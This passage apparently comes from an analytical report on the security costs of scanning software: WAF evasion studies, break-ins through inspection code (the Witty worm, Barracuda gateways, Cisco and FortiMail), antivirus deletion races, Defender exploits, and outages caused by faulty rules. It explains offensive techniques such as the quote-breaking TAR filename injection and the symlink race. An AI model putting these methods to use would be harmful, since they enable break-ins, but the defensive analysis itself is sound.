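Defenders of WAFs can reply that most experiments test default settings and that administrators can choose stricter ones. In Karakoc and Yilmaz's experiments, moving ModSecurity from level 1 to level 2 stopped almost every attack, including those built on the published examples. But stricter rules also tend to block more legitimate requests, which is why level 1 is the default. A shop may soon return to level 1 if its WAF rejects customers with an apostrophe in their name. The study did not measure how many legitimate requests were blocked.

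Another kind of tuning is to describe normal input and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) learns such rules from a site's own traffic, and its evaluation includes attacks known to bypass the Core Rule Set. This approach should help against disguised attacks. It may not help if the WAF parses the request incorrectly, since even a rule that allows only digits has no effect when the WAF cannot find the field.

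Learned detectors can also resist simple disguises. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) tested one on 2,291 malicious queries. The detector caught 99.74% of them, and random capitals or extra tabs made no difference. Percent codes reduced the figure to 99.17%. Comments inserted into the query reduced it to 96.38%, raising the number of missed attacks from about 6 to 83. The test used disguises chosen in advance, and an attacker who could query the detector repeatedly might find better ones.

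The second reply is that most attacks are automated and use no such tricks. Karakoc and Yilmaz cite an earlier study in which commercial WAFs stopped 94% of the attacks that SQLMap generated. In their own tests, ModSecurity stopped 87% of SQLMap's attacks. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports a similar result for Burp, another common testing tool. ModSecurity at its default level detected 792 of Burp's 901 SQL injections, or about 88%. A WAF with ordinary settings can therefore block most of what a standard tool sends, but an attacker who can send hundreds of requests may need only one to succeed.

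Bod warns testers that searching for a new bypass also takes many suspicious requests, which defenders can easily notice and block, and advises them to look for mistakes in the WAF's configuration first. Sites lose some of this protection once someone publishes a bypass, because other attackers can then use it without searching. Whisker offered its tricks as command-line options in 1999, so its users did not need to understand them. None of these studies measured how many real attacks use evasion, so the claim that few do is plausible but unproven.

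The third reply is that a bypass matters only if the application has a flaw. An SQL injection does nothing to an application that never runs a visitor's text as a command, so the 1,207 bypasses should not be treated as 1,207 ways to break into websites. Bod uses the same point to argue that companies should fix their applications rather than depend on a WAF.

But companies install WAFs largely because they cannot be sure that their applications have no flaws. When they use a virtual patch, both they and attackers already know about a flaw. They may have written the rule within hours of learning about it, as many did for Log4Shell in 2021. Until developers fix the application, attackers need only one way around that rule to exploit the flaw.

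## Incidents: attackers who broke in through the scanner

At least four times since 2004, attackers have broken into computers through the code that a security product uses to inspect untrusted input. In the first case, they broke into about 12,000 computers. In the other three, they took over gateways that scan email for companies and governments.

A mail gateway or firewall contains inspection code that parses traffic, but it usually also has a management interface, such as a web page where administrators change settings. Attackers have broken in through those pages too. Any device with a web page can be attacked this way, whereas a break-in through the inspection code is possible only because the product inspects traffic.

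### The Witty worm

On the evening of Friday 19 March 2004, a worm began to attack firewalls and intrusion detection systems made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next without help. The products attacked included the BlackICE firewall and several versions of RealSecure, a product that Ptacek and Newsham had tested in 1998. The worm contained the words "insert witty message here", so people called it Witty.

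The ISS products shared a module that analysed network traffic, including messages from the chat service ICQ. Shannon and Moore (2004) explain in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that the module assumed any packet from port 4000 was a reply from an ICQ server. (A port is a number that identifies which program a packet belongs to.) Such a reply can contain a user's nickname, first name, last name and email address. According to MITRE's catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2004-0362*, overlong values in these fields overflowed the memory set aside for them and let an attacker run code.

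One packet was enough to infect a computer, but only if the computer had an ISS product on it. The owner did not have to use ICQ, open anything or even be at the keyboard.

The security company eEye had found the flaw on 8 March and announced it together with ISS on 18 March, when ISS released corrected versions. Witty appeared the next day, the shortest gap between an announcement and a worm that anyone had recorded. On each infected computer, it worked as follows:

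1. It sent 20,000 copies of itself to random internet addresses, as fast as the connection allowed.
2. It picked a random place on the hard disk and overwrote about 65 KB there with data from the ISS module.
3. It started again from the first step, until someone restarted the computer or the damage crashed it for good.

Shannon and Moore tracked the worm with a "network telescope", a block containing about one in 256 of all internet addresses but almost no real computers. The worm picked addresses at random, so about one in 256 of its packets went to the block, and they could observe nearly every infected machine. They counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. A worm starting from a single computer could not have found so many by chance in that time, so its author must have had a list of vulnerable machines or launched it from computers they already controlled.

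The number of active infections peaked after about 45 minutes, when Witty had infected most of the vulnerable computers. Shannon and Moore put the total number of infected computers at 12,000 at most. Half of these were inactive within twelve hours, which they attribute mainly to the worm destroying its hosts.

Earlier worms had appeared weeks after a flaw was announced and had infected many people who didn't know what software they were running. Witty's victims had taken the trouble to install a firewall, and the worm could infect them only through that firewall. They had one day to install the corrected version. Shannon and Moore concluded that a security model in which users install patches themselves was not viable.

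Witty infected fewer computers than Slammer, a worm from the year before that had infected at least 75,000 through Microsoft's database software. People who used less common software had considered themselves fairly safe from worms, and Witty showed that they were not.

### Barracuda's email gateways

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance, a computer sold with its software already installed, that scans an organisation's incoming and outgoing mail. In May 2023 Barracuda discovered that attackers had been breaking into these gateways by emailing them archives. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, describe the investigation by Mandiant, the security company that Barracuda hired. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix.)

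The flaw was in the code that unpacked TAR archives. To extract a file, the gateway wrote out a command and passed it to the shell, the program that runs typed commands on Linux. The command ended with the file's name in single quotation marks, which tell the shell to treat the name as plain text. But the sender chooses the name, and the gateway did not check whether it contained quotation marks of its own. In simplified form:

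| Name of the file in the archive | End of the gateway's command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `report.doc` | `'report.doc'` | the gateway extracts the file |
| `` '`reboot`' `` | `` ''`reboot`'' `` | the gateway restarts |

In the second row, the quotation mark in the name closes the quotation that the gateway opened, so "reboot" falls outside the quoted text. The shell runs it as a command because it is between backticks.

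This is the same mistake as in an SQL injection. The attack does not corrupt memory, so ASLR would not have made it harder. The attackers' archives held five files, and only the first file's name mattered. That name contained a command that connected the gateway to the attackers' server, from which they could send further commands. The files themselves contained random characters.

The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) points out that the gateway only had to receive the email for the attack to work, because the flaw was in the scanning process. The attackers' messages were badly written, and some still had unfilled placeholders. Larsen and colleagues think this was deliberate. A filter may catch a message that looks like ordinary spam, and an analyst probably won't study it, but the gateway may already have unpacked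 the attachment by then.

The earliest known attack dates from 10 October 2022, more than seven months before Barracuda discovered the campaign on 19 May 2023. Mandiant, which calls the group UNC4841, assessed with high confidence that it was spying for China. Almost a third of the affected organisations that Mandiant identified were government agencies. On a few gateways, the attackers searched the stored mail for messages involving particular people, including academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong and government officials in Southeast Asia. They also used some gateways to move further into the victims' networks.

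The attackers also added code to the modules that process incoming mail, so that a gateway would react to an attachment with a certain name or decrypt and run commands hidden in an email's header. They could then control the gateway by sending it an email.

### Why Barracuda told customers to replace the devices

Barracuda sent a patch to the gateways one day after it identified the flaw. The patch stopped new break-ins, as far as Barracuda could tell, but it did not remove attackers already inside. The attackers altered their malware within days, and between 22 and 24 May they targeted victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June Barracuda told customers to replace every affected gateway, even if it had been patched.

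According to Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, Barracuda said about 5% of active gateways showed signs of a break-in, and that malware was still running on some of them despite further patches. The security company Rapid7 counted roughly 11,000 vulnerable gateways on the internet. If that was close to the number in use, about 550 gateways showed signs of a break-in.

Nicholas Weaver, an outside researcher in Berkeley, thought the attackers had probably corrupted the firmware, the low-level software a device needs to start, which would explain why a patch was not enough. The malware that Larsen and colleagues describe used more conventional methods. It restarted itself through the gateway's startup files and scheduled tasks, and one component hid inside the kernel.

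Replacement makes sense even without corrupted firmware, because an attacker with full control of a gateway can falsify the results of any check that runs on it. The FBI reported that the attackers had often hidden their traces so well that scanning the gateway alone was unlikely to reveal them, and advised customers to search their other network logs instead. In August the FBI went further than Barracuda, calling the patches ineffective and telling customers to remove all the gateways, not just those with signs of a break-in.

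After Barracuda recommended replacement, the group quickly installed another backdoor on selected targets, according to a later Mandiant report quoted by TechTarget, a technology news site. Mandiant concluded that the group had prepared tools to keep its access to the most valuable victims.

In December 2023 the same group broke into a limited number of gateways through another parser. WA SOC's *Barracuda ESG Appliance Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from the Western Australian government, explains that the gateway's virus scanner, Amavis, used an open-source library to read Excel files. A crafted spreadsheet could make the library run the attackers' code. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023) names two backdoors that attackers could install this way, both from the first campaign. Symantec's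 engine had also inherited flaws from libraries it used.

Barracuda fixed the second flaw faster. The Australian government's cybersecurity centre reports that all active gateways automatically received an update on 21 December, days before most governments issued warnings (ASD's ACSC, 2023).

### Attacks on scanning appliances in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have since targeted several security appliances through their web pages. One was FortiWeb, Fortinet's web application firewall. In November 2025, CISA warned in *Fortinet Releases Security Advisory for Relative Path Traversal Vulnerability Affecting FortiWeb Products* (2025) that attackers were exploiting a path traversal flaw to run administrative commands without logging in. The `..\` attack against IIS in 2001 was also a path traversal.

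A WAF is supposed to block such requests before they reach a website. But Fortinet's advisory places the flaw in the graphical interface, so it was not in the code that inspects visitors' traffic. CISA advised customers who could not update immediately to turn off web access on internet-facing interfaces and to look for administrator accounts they had not created.

The next case involved Cisco's email gateway and a related product that manages several gateways. Both have an optional feature, Spam Quarantine, which holds suspected spam for people to review. According to Cisco, the feature did not properly check web requests, so an attacker could run commands as root. The flaw affected only appliances on which an administrator had turned the feature on and made it reachable from the internet, neither of which is the default.

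*Cal CSIC Cyber Advisory Remote Execution Affecting Multiple Cisco Products*, from California's cybersecurity centre, dates the first attacks to late November 2025 or earlier. Cisco noticed them on 10 December and released a fix on 15 January 2026. The Hacker News' *Cisco Patches Zero-Day RCE Exploited by China-Linked APT in Secure Email Gateways* (2026) attributes the attacks to another group with links to China. The attackers took over a mail scanner without exploiting its mail scanning.

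In September 2026 Cisco disclosed another flaw in the same gateway, this time in the inspection code. Zorz (2026) reports in *Cisco patches actively exploited email gateway zero-day (CVE-2026-76461)* that an attacker could put SQL statements in an email, and the gateway's parsing code would let them through to a database. From there the attacker could run commands as root. As with Barracuda, text from an email could become a command without anyone opening the message.

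The flaw affected the gateway in every configuration, so customers could not avoid it by turning off a feature, according to the security blog *Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026). The US government gave its agencies until 17 September to fix it. Cisco's cloud version was also vulnerable, and Cisco contacted the cloud customers after finding malicious activity on their devices.

We know little about these attacks. Kapko (2026) reports in *Cisco warns customers of actively exploited zero-day in email gateways* that Cisco did not describe the attacks or say how many customers they affected. Their duration is also slightly uncertain, because Trent writes that Cisco learned of them in September 2026, while Zorz gives September 2025, probably by mistake. Cisco told customers to search the gateway's mail logs for suspicious SQL, but warned that an attacker with root access could have deleted the evidence.

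Two more cases followed in October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Critical FortiMail zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-104286)*, reported attacks on FortiMail, Fortinet's email gateway. The Hacker News' *Critical FortiMail Zero-Day Flaw Exploited in Attacks Allows Unauthenticated Arbitrary File Writes* (2026) describes how attackers used crafted web requests to write files to the device. This suggests they got in through a web interface, since mail does not arrive in web requests. Two weeks later, eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Email Gateway Zero-Day Under Attack, Root Access at Risk* (2026) reported attacks on yet another flaw in Cisco's gateway.

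| Attacks known from | Product | What the attacker sent | Location of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | ISS firewalls (Witty) | network packet | inspection code |
| October 2022 | Barracuda gateway | email with a TAR archive | inspection code |
| December 2023 | Barracuda gateway | email with a spreadsheet | inspection code |
| November 2025 | FortiWeb | web request | management interface |
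| November 2025 | Cisco gateway, CVE-2025-20393 | web request | web interface for quarantined mail |
| September 2026 | Cisco gateway, CVE-2026-76461 | email containing SQL | inspection code |
| October 2026 | FortiMail | web request | probably a web interface |
| October 2026 | Cisco gateway, CVE-2026-76519 | unclear | unclear |

The table is not a complete list, so we can't use it to estimate what share of attacks on scanners go through the inspection code. It does show that a headline about an exploited firewall or mail gateway is poor evidence about the dangers of parsing. Administrators can also do more to protect the web interfaces than the inspection code, because they can usually hide a management page from the internet with little inconvenience, while a mail gateway has to accept mail from strangers to be useful.

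### What the leaked documents of 2015 establish

In June 2015 the news site The Intercept published documents about antivirus software from the files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In one document, from 2008, the British agency GCHQ sought legal cover for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code). GCHQ described Kaspersky's antivirus software as an obstacle to its hacking and wanted to be able to exploit such products and avoid detection by them. NSA slides described monitoring emails that people sent to antivirus companies about new malware, and listed more than 20 other companies as potential targets.

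The documents show that two well-funded agencies studied antivirus products and thought it worthwhile to look for weaknesses in them. They do not show that either agency ever took over a computer through an antivirus parser. Much of the work they describe had other purposes, such as helping the agencies' own malware avoid detection.

### Many flaws, few known attacks

Auditors have found a great many flaws in desktop antivirus engines, but known mass attacks through the file parsers of those engines are rare. None of the incidents above is an example, since Witty attacked firewalls and the later attackers went after appliances. (Exploits that use Defender to give someone already on a machine higher privileges are a different problem.)

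Fast automatic updates may explain part of the gap. When a vendor can repair most of its customers' engines within a day or two, an attacker who learns of a flaw from the announcement has little time to use it. Witty's author had more time because many ISS customers had to install the new version themselves. But updates only help against flaws the vendor knows about. Barracuda delivered its first patch in a day, after attackers had been using the flaw for seven months. Updates can therefore explain the absence of more worms like Witty better than the absence of attacks that use secret flaws.

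Another possible explanation, though it seems weak, is that the market is divided among too many engines. An exploit for one engine doesn't work on a computer that runs another, so a criminal may prefer a flaw in Windows or a popular browser.

The Witty worm spread among only twelve thousand computers, and there were probably about as many Barracuda gateways. Many antivirus products share an engine, and Microsoft's comes with Windows, so a flaw in Microsoft's engine would reach a very large number of machines.

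Easier routes seem a stronger explanation. Someone who wants to infect home computers can send a convincing email or buy stolen passwords. To exploit memory corruption in an antivirus engine, they would usually have to defeat ASLR and make the attack work on several versions of the product. The attacks on mail gateways fit this explanation. At least two of the three exploited parser flaws let the attackers write a command as ordinary text, which works regardless of memory layout. Other attackers avoided the parsers and used a web page instead.

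A gateway is also worth more effort to an attacker than a typical desktop is. It handles the mail of a whole organisation, accepts messages from anyone, and often has no other security product monitoring it. This may be why spies have attacked gateways through their parsers while criminals have mostly left desktop engines alone.

Finally, some attacks may have gone unnoticed, though this is a weak explanation for the lack of known mass attacks. A mass attack would be hard to conceal for years, because some attempts would fail and crash the engine, and sooner or later a victim would send one of the files to an analyst. A spy who used such a flaw on a few dozen computers might well have escaped notice. People noticed Witty at once because it flooded the internet and destroyed disks, but Shannon and Moore warned that a quieter attacker could use any flaw that a worm could. The Barracuda campaign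 shows how long a quiet attack can last, and an attacker who controls a desktop antivirus engine can hide at least as well.

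## Incidents: scanners that harmed the machines they guarded

A scanner can do serious damage even if nobody takes it over. Antivirus software can delete almost any file on a computer, and a web application firewall can block every request to a website. Attackers have tricked scanners into deleting or blocking the wrong things, but vendors caused the largest failures by accident.

### Virus signatures planted in harmless files

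In 2014 Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of its transactions, turned out to contain the signature of Stoned, an old DOS virus. Microsoft Security Essentials mistook the blockchain file for the virus and removed it. It is unclear who put the signature there or whether they meant to cause harm.

In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues studied how an attacker could deliberately make a scanner harm the machine it guards. The attacker first needs some of the scanner's signatures, which most vendors keep secret. The researchers recovered signatures by inverting the bytes in one part of a known malicious file and scanning it again. If the scanner no longer raised an alarm, the signature depended on something in that part. They then divided that part into smaller pieces and tested each one, down to single bytes. This method works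 on any scanner and doesn't require reverse-engineering the engine.

Their paper of the following year, *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, applied the method to ClamAV and four commercial products, using 9,969 malicious files. The researchers could check their results for ClamAV, which publishes its signatures, and about half of the recovered signatures matched the originals almost perfectly. Across the five products, 38% of the signatures were byte patterns that the scanner searches for inside a file. Most of the others were hashes, fingerprints calculated from a whole file or a large section of it. Hashes are little use for this attack because the attacker would have to plant the entire section.

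The researchers then inserted the byte patterns into harmless Windows programs, without regard to where they belonged. The scanners flagged 68% of the altered programs overall, an average raised by ClamAV, which flagged 95%. The four commercial products flagged 89%, 94%, 58% and 23%, or about 55% when their patterns are pooled. The product that flagged 23% apparently checked whether a pattern made sense in its surroundings.

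An attacker can rarely edit a victim's files directly, but many programs store text that strangers send them. Linux, for instance, records the user name from every failed login in a log file. Someone guessing passwords could finish by trying to log in under a name that matches a ClamAV signature. If the administrator has told ClamAV to remove infected files, it removes the log, and with it the evidence of the guessing. In a second demonstration, one email made a commercial product delete or quarantine a Thunderbird user's inbox, which Thunderbird keeps in a single file. In a third, a website set a cookie whose name matched a signature. Another product then blocked access to Chrome's cookie database, so the user had to log in to websites again.

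A different scanner on the mail gateway might not stop the email. Only about 5% of the signatures overlapped completely with another vendor's, so text that triggers the desktop scanner will often pass through the gateway undetected.

The attack works only if the program accepts the text's characters and stores them unchanged, and if the scanner acts without waiting for confirmation. Wressnegger and colleagues write that they found suitable signatures for every scanner and character set, but their results list none for one product in the character set that login names require. However, they searched only about 30 to 40 malware families per product for these demonstrations, and an attacker could search many more.

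### Deleting the wrong file

A user with an account on the machine does not need to plant anything in the target file. RACK911 Labs' *Exploiting (Almost) Every Antivirus Software*, published in 2020, describes how such a user could make antivirus products delete files that the user had no right to touch. The attack uses a race condition, a flaw in which someone changes a thing between a program's check of it and its use:

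1. The user creates a folder and saves the harmless EICAR test file in it. The file has the same name as the system file that the user wants to destroy.
2. The antivirus product scans the test file and decides to delete it.
3. Before the deletion, the user replaces the folder with a link to a system folder.
4. The product goes back to the same path, follows the link and deletes the system file.

The product identified the test file correctly but did not check that the path still led to the same file a few seconds later. Kaspersky's product for the Mac left a gap of six to eight seconds. With some other products the timing did not matter, because the user could repeat the attempt until it worked.

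RACK911 Labs could disable the antivirus product this way, or damage the operating system enough to require reinstalling it. On Windows it could delete only files that were not in use, though some products deleted in-use files at the next restart. It lists 28 affected products for Windows, macOS and Linux, all confirmed by their vendors. It says every lesser-known product people asked about was also vulnerable, but does not name them.

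The company began notifying vendors in autumn 2018, and almost all of them had released patches by late April 2020. It advised carrying out file operations with the lowest possible rights, especially in folders that ordinary users can change.

### Microsoft Defender in 2026

The same kind of mistake caused a series of problems for Microsoft in 2026. From April, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published exploits for Defender and other products without warning the vendors. In September the researcher revealed their identity as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*.

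| Exploit | Published | Effect | Fixed | Confirmed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer (CVE-2026-33825) | April | full control | by 20 April | yes, including ransomware |
| RedSun (CVE-2026-41091) | April | full control | May | yes |
| UnDefend (CVE-2026-45498) | April | denial of service | May | yes |
| RoguePlanet (CVE-2026-50656) | 9 June | full control | 8 July | none known in July |
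| ShieldBreak (CVE-2026-69414) | mid-August | full control | 3 September | none listed by Cyderes |
| ShieldCrash | 8 September | reading protected files (claimed) | no fix at publication | none reported by 25 October |

All of these except UnDefend, whose only known effect is denial of service, redirect a file operation that Defender performs with high privileges. As in the RACK911 Labs attack, an ordinary user changes where a path leads at the right moment, so Defender reads or writes a different file. A redirected write can replace a program that Windows later runs with full rights, and a redirected read can expose the file that holds the hashed passwords of the machine's accounts, including the administrator's.

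The exploits redirect Defender in different ways. According to the security company Cyderes (2026), BlueHammer abused the process that updates Defender's virus definitions, RoguePlanet used a virtual disk, and ShieldBreak used the Windows feature that fetches files from cloud storage when someone opens them. All three combine Windows features that each work as intended, and none relies on memory corruption.

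This makes the flaws hard to fix one at a time. *Microsoft Scrambles To Patch ShieldBreak Zero-Day Flaw In Windows Defender* (Harper, 2026) describes RoguePlanet as a race that the attacker only sometimes won. Microsoft's fix closed that route. About five weeks later, the researcher who had discovered RoguePlanet published ShieldBreak, which reached the same result by another route and, the researcher said, worked every time. In SecurityWeek's *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026), Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar suggested that Microsoft may need to redesign this part of Defender instead of issuing another narrow patch.

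The evidence for ShieldCrash is weaker. Cyderes ran the published code on a fully patched Windows 11 machine and tried to read three protected files of different sizes. Each time, the output was a 2,505,480-byte copy of an ordinary Windows library, which the exploit had made during its preparations. The exploit author's own screenshot shows an output of about the same size, far too big for the file it was supposed to contain. The published code therefore doesn't do what its author claimed. But it failed because Defender still had a log file open at the wrong moment, not because a defence stopped it, so a better-timed version might work.

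BlueHammer is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because it too was faulty when the researcher released it in April, and other people repaired it. *Microsoft Defender Flaws Exploited on Windows, Two Left Unpatched* (Johnivan, 2026) reported that by 20 April attackers were using all three of that month's exploits, and only BlueHammer had a patch. *Microsoft Patches Exploited UnDefend and RedSun Defender Zero-Days* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the US government urged users to install the May fixes for the other two by 3 June. At the end of June, CISA confirmed that ransomware groups were using BlueHammer.

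An advisory from Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM (2026), reported no confirmed attacks involving RoguePlanet. As of 25 October, OffSeq's *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026) listed no reported exploitation of ShieldCrash, and CISA had not added ShieldCrash to its list of exploited flaws.

Other exploits weaken Defender without taking control of the machine. The Hacker News' *Researcher Drops BigDiskBuster Zero-Day PoC That Blocks Microsoft Defender Updates* (2026) describes a program that fills the disk so that Defender has no room for new virus definitions. Defender can keep scanning with outdated definitions, but it in effect fails open for new malware, and the user may not notice. Microsoft had published neither a patch nor an advisory when the article appeared.

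In late summer the same researcher released exploits for products from four vendors besides Microsoft: CrowdStrike, Kaspersky, Avast and Nvidia. According to an earlier report by Cyderes (2026), the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed that three of the four exploits worked and judged that the other only caused a crash. By 4 September nobody had identified attacks using them, and only Kaspersky had said that its flaw was fixed.

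### Why the attacker needs access first

The attacks by RACK911 Labs and Nightmare Eclipse require a program already running on the machine, because they rearrange folders while the scanner works. A malicious email cannot do that, although it can exploit a parser as soon as the scanner opens it. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Defender* (2026) accordingly lists RedSun as a local attack that requires low privileges and no action by another user.

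An attacker can run a local exploit by persuading someone to open a malicious program, or by logging in over the internet with a stolen password. Harper was therefore too reassuring in writing that these exploits require direct access to the hardware and so hardly concern home users. Once run, the exploit turns an ordinary account into full control, which lets ransomware switch off the antivirus product and encrypt everyone's files. These flaws make a break-in much worse, but the attacker needs another way in first.

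A sandbox around the parser would not prevent this, because the parser works correctly and recognises the test file. The damage happens afterwards, when a privileged part of the product acts on the result, and in Defender that part runs outside the sandbox. A safer product would keep a handle to the file it scanned and use it to delete that file, without looking up the path again. It could also act with the permissions of the file's owner, so that a redirected deletion would fail if the owner could not delete the target directly.

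### Cloudflare, July 2019

Scanners have also caused large outages with no attacker involved. Cloudflare runs a network that sits in front of millions of websites and offers a web application firewall. On 2 July 2019 it released a new firewall rule to detect malicious scripts in web requests. By Cloudflare's own account, the rule used up almost all the processing power on the machines that handle its web traffic worldwide. Visitors saw error pages, and Cloudflare's traffic fell by as much as 82%. The outage lasted 27 minutes.

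The rule was a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of texts. The part that caused the trouble, as Cloudflare simplified it, was `.*.*=.*`. Each `.*` means "any number of characters", so the pattern matches any text with an equals sign in it. When the text has no equals sign, the pattern-matching program tries every way of dividing the text between the first `.*` and the second, from every possible starting point, before reporting that there is no match. A text of *n* characters gives it (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/6 combinations to try, which is 1,771 for 20 characters but more than 1.3 million for 200. Programmers call this catastrophic backtracking.

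Cloudflare had released the rule in a trial mode that logged matches without blocking anything. This gave no protection, because the firewall still had to run the pattern to detect matches. Cloudflare's tests did not measure processor use, and a few weeks earlier an engineer had accidentally removed a safeguard against patterns that use too much processor time.

The firewall failed closed, so most requests never reached the websites. Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching their control panel, which also depended on the network. They eventually switched the firewall off everywhere, which made it fail open. Traffic recovered within two minutes, but customers had no firewall for about 45 minutes, until Cloudflare removed the rule and tested the result.

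### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors programs for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules, and computers that received them began to crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but many of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks.

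CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to a type of rule defined with 21 fields, when the code that ran the rules supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the code never read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the code tried to read a 21st value and read memory past the end of its list instead. The program that checked new rules before release was also written as if 21 values would be supplied, so it approved the file.

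CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed kept crashing at startup before they could receive the correction. Someone often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online ten days after the update.

An error in the Windows kernel stops the whole computer, not just one program, because the system's memory may be corrupted afterwards. The machines therefore failed closed, stopping entirely whatever their owners would have preferred. A hospital might reasonably have chosen to keep its computers running without Falcon for an hour.

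### Cloudflare, December 2025

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was trying to protect customers against a newly published flaw in React, a widely used web framework. Its firewall kept up to 128 KB of each request body in memory for inspection, and the company was gradually rolling out a 1 MB limit so that attackers could not hide an attack further into the body. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off, using a system that applies changes to the entire network within seconds.

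Switching off the tool meant skipping a rule that started another set of rules. Cloudflare's older software skipped the rule correctly, but then tried to read the results of that other set, which had never run. This caused an error on every request that passed through that code. The mistake had been there for years, but nobody had switched off a rule of this type before.

The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected the customers who used both the older software and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The firewall again failed closed, returning an error instead of the page.

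### Rules and updates are also input

In each outage, software that had been running normally failed when it received a new rule or setting. A scanner has to interpret its rules, and an unusual rule can expose a bug in the interpreter just as an unusual file can expose one in a parser. Vendors nevertheless tend to treat rules as data that is safer to change than code. Rules may also get less suspicion than files because they come from the vendor.

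Rule updates also get less time than software updates before they reach every customer. In 2019 Cloudflare released its software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent firewall rules everywhere at once. CrowdStrike let customers stay a version or two behind on the software itself, but this did not delay new detection rules. The vendors had good reason to send rules out quickly, since attackers can start using a flaw within hours of its announcement.

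All three failures appeared within minutes, so a short trial on 1% of machines would very likely have revealed them and probably prevented most of the damage. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its rules after its outage. Cloudflare promised the same for firewall rules in 2019, but the change that caused the 2025 failure went through a different system. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because a faulty file for its bot detector had caused an even longer outage less than three weeks earlier.

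After the 2025 outage Cloudflare also said that it would replace code that fails closed. If a configuration file is faulty, the software should return to a version known to work or let traffic through without the check. Returning to a working version is better where one is available. Letting traffic through would have kept the websites online that morning but removed the firewall's protection while attackers were looking for sites with the React flaw. Restoring the previous rules, which had worked a minute earlier, would have kept all traffic flowing with most of the protection in place.

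## Statistics: whether adding a scanner reduces harm

A scanner is worth adding if it prevents more expected harm than it adds. Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The harm prevented includes only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so a firewall that blocks an attack on a flaw the application doesn't have prevents no harm. The harm added includes takeovers, outages and false alarms.

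### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a firm without a mail scanner would suffer one serious infection every two years, each costing $40,000. A scanner that stops 80% of these infections prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × $40,000 = $16,000 of harm a year. The table compares a scanner running with full privileges on the mail server with one running in isolation. All the figures are invented.

| Per year | Privileged scanner | Isolated scanner |
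|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Probability of takeover | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from a takeover | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss from takeover | $5,000 | $200 |
| Outages and false alarms | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Net benefit | $9,000 | $13,800 |

An attacker who takes over the privileged scanner controls the mail server and can move on to the rest of the network. An attacker who takes over the isolated scanner can read the messages being scanned and let malicious ones through, but cannot easily reach other systems.

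Both scanners are worth having at these figures. But the privileged one does more harm than good once the yearly probability of takeover exceeds 2.8% ($14,000 ÷ $500,000), whereas the isolated one remains worthwhile up to 70%. The same privileged scanner could therefore reduce harm for a small shop but increase it for a foreign ministry, which spies are much more likely to attack.

### n.runs and McAfee on running several engines

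In 2008 n.runs and McAfee argued publicly about the balance between the protection antivirus software gives and the flaws it adds, after n.runs announced a large count of antivirus flaws. Ryan Permeh of McAfee wrote that, according to n.runs, a company is less secure with antivirus software than without it. In a reply included in Help Net Security's *Vulnerabilities in Anti-Virus Software*, n.runs denied believing this and called antivirus software, even from several vendors, a requirement. It claimed that each additional engine brings more parsing bugs.

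To illustrate this, n.runs imagined a company that sends every email through three engines. It compared the combined detection rate with the attack surface, which it measured by the number of file formats the engines support, and multiplied the formats by an estimated number of flaws in each. It described its detection rates as examples and based the number of flaws on its own audits. With invented numbers, and assuming that each engine detects 90% of malware independently and has five flaws in its parsers, such a calculation looks like this:

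| Engines | Malware detected | Flaws an email can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 |
| 2 | 99% | 10 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 15 |

The second engine adds nine percentage points of detection and the third adds less than one, but each adds five flaws. At some point, another engine is no longer worth the risk. That point probably comes sooner than these figures suggest, because engines tend to miss the same new malware. Adding a second product that uses the same engine changes both detection and the number of flaws very little. The number of flaws alone doesn't measure harm, because harm also depends on what an attacker can do after exploiting one.

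McAfee also said it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the reported flaws to attack its products. n.runs replied that it reported flaws so that vendors could fix them before attackers used them, and that professional attackers rarely use known flaws. It knew of two publicly documented cases of intruders entering a network through antivirus software on a mail server. It also cited the security company Immunity, which had described breaking into a company this way and secretly moving data in and out for weeks. Immunity's account shows that a skilled team could do this, but not how often criminals did.

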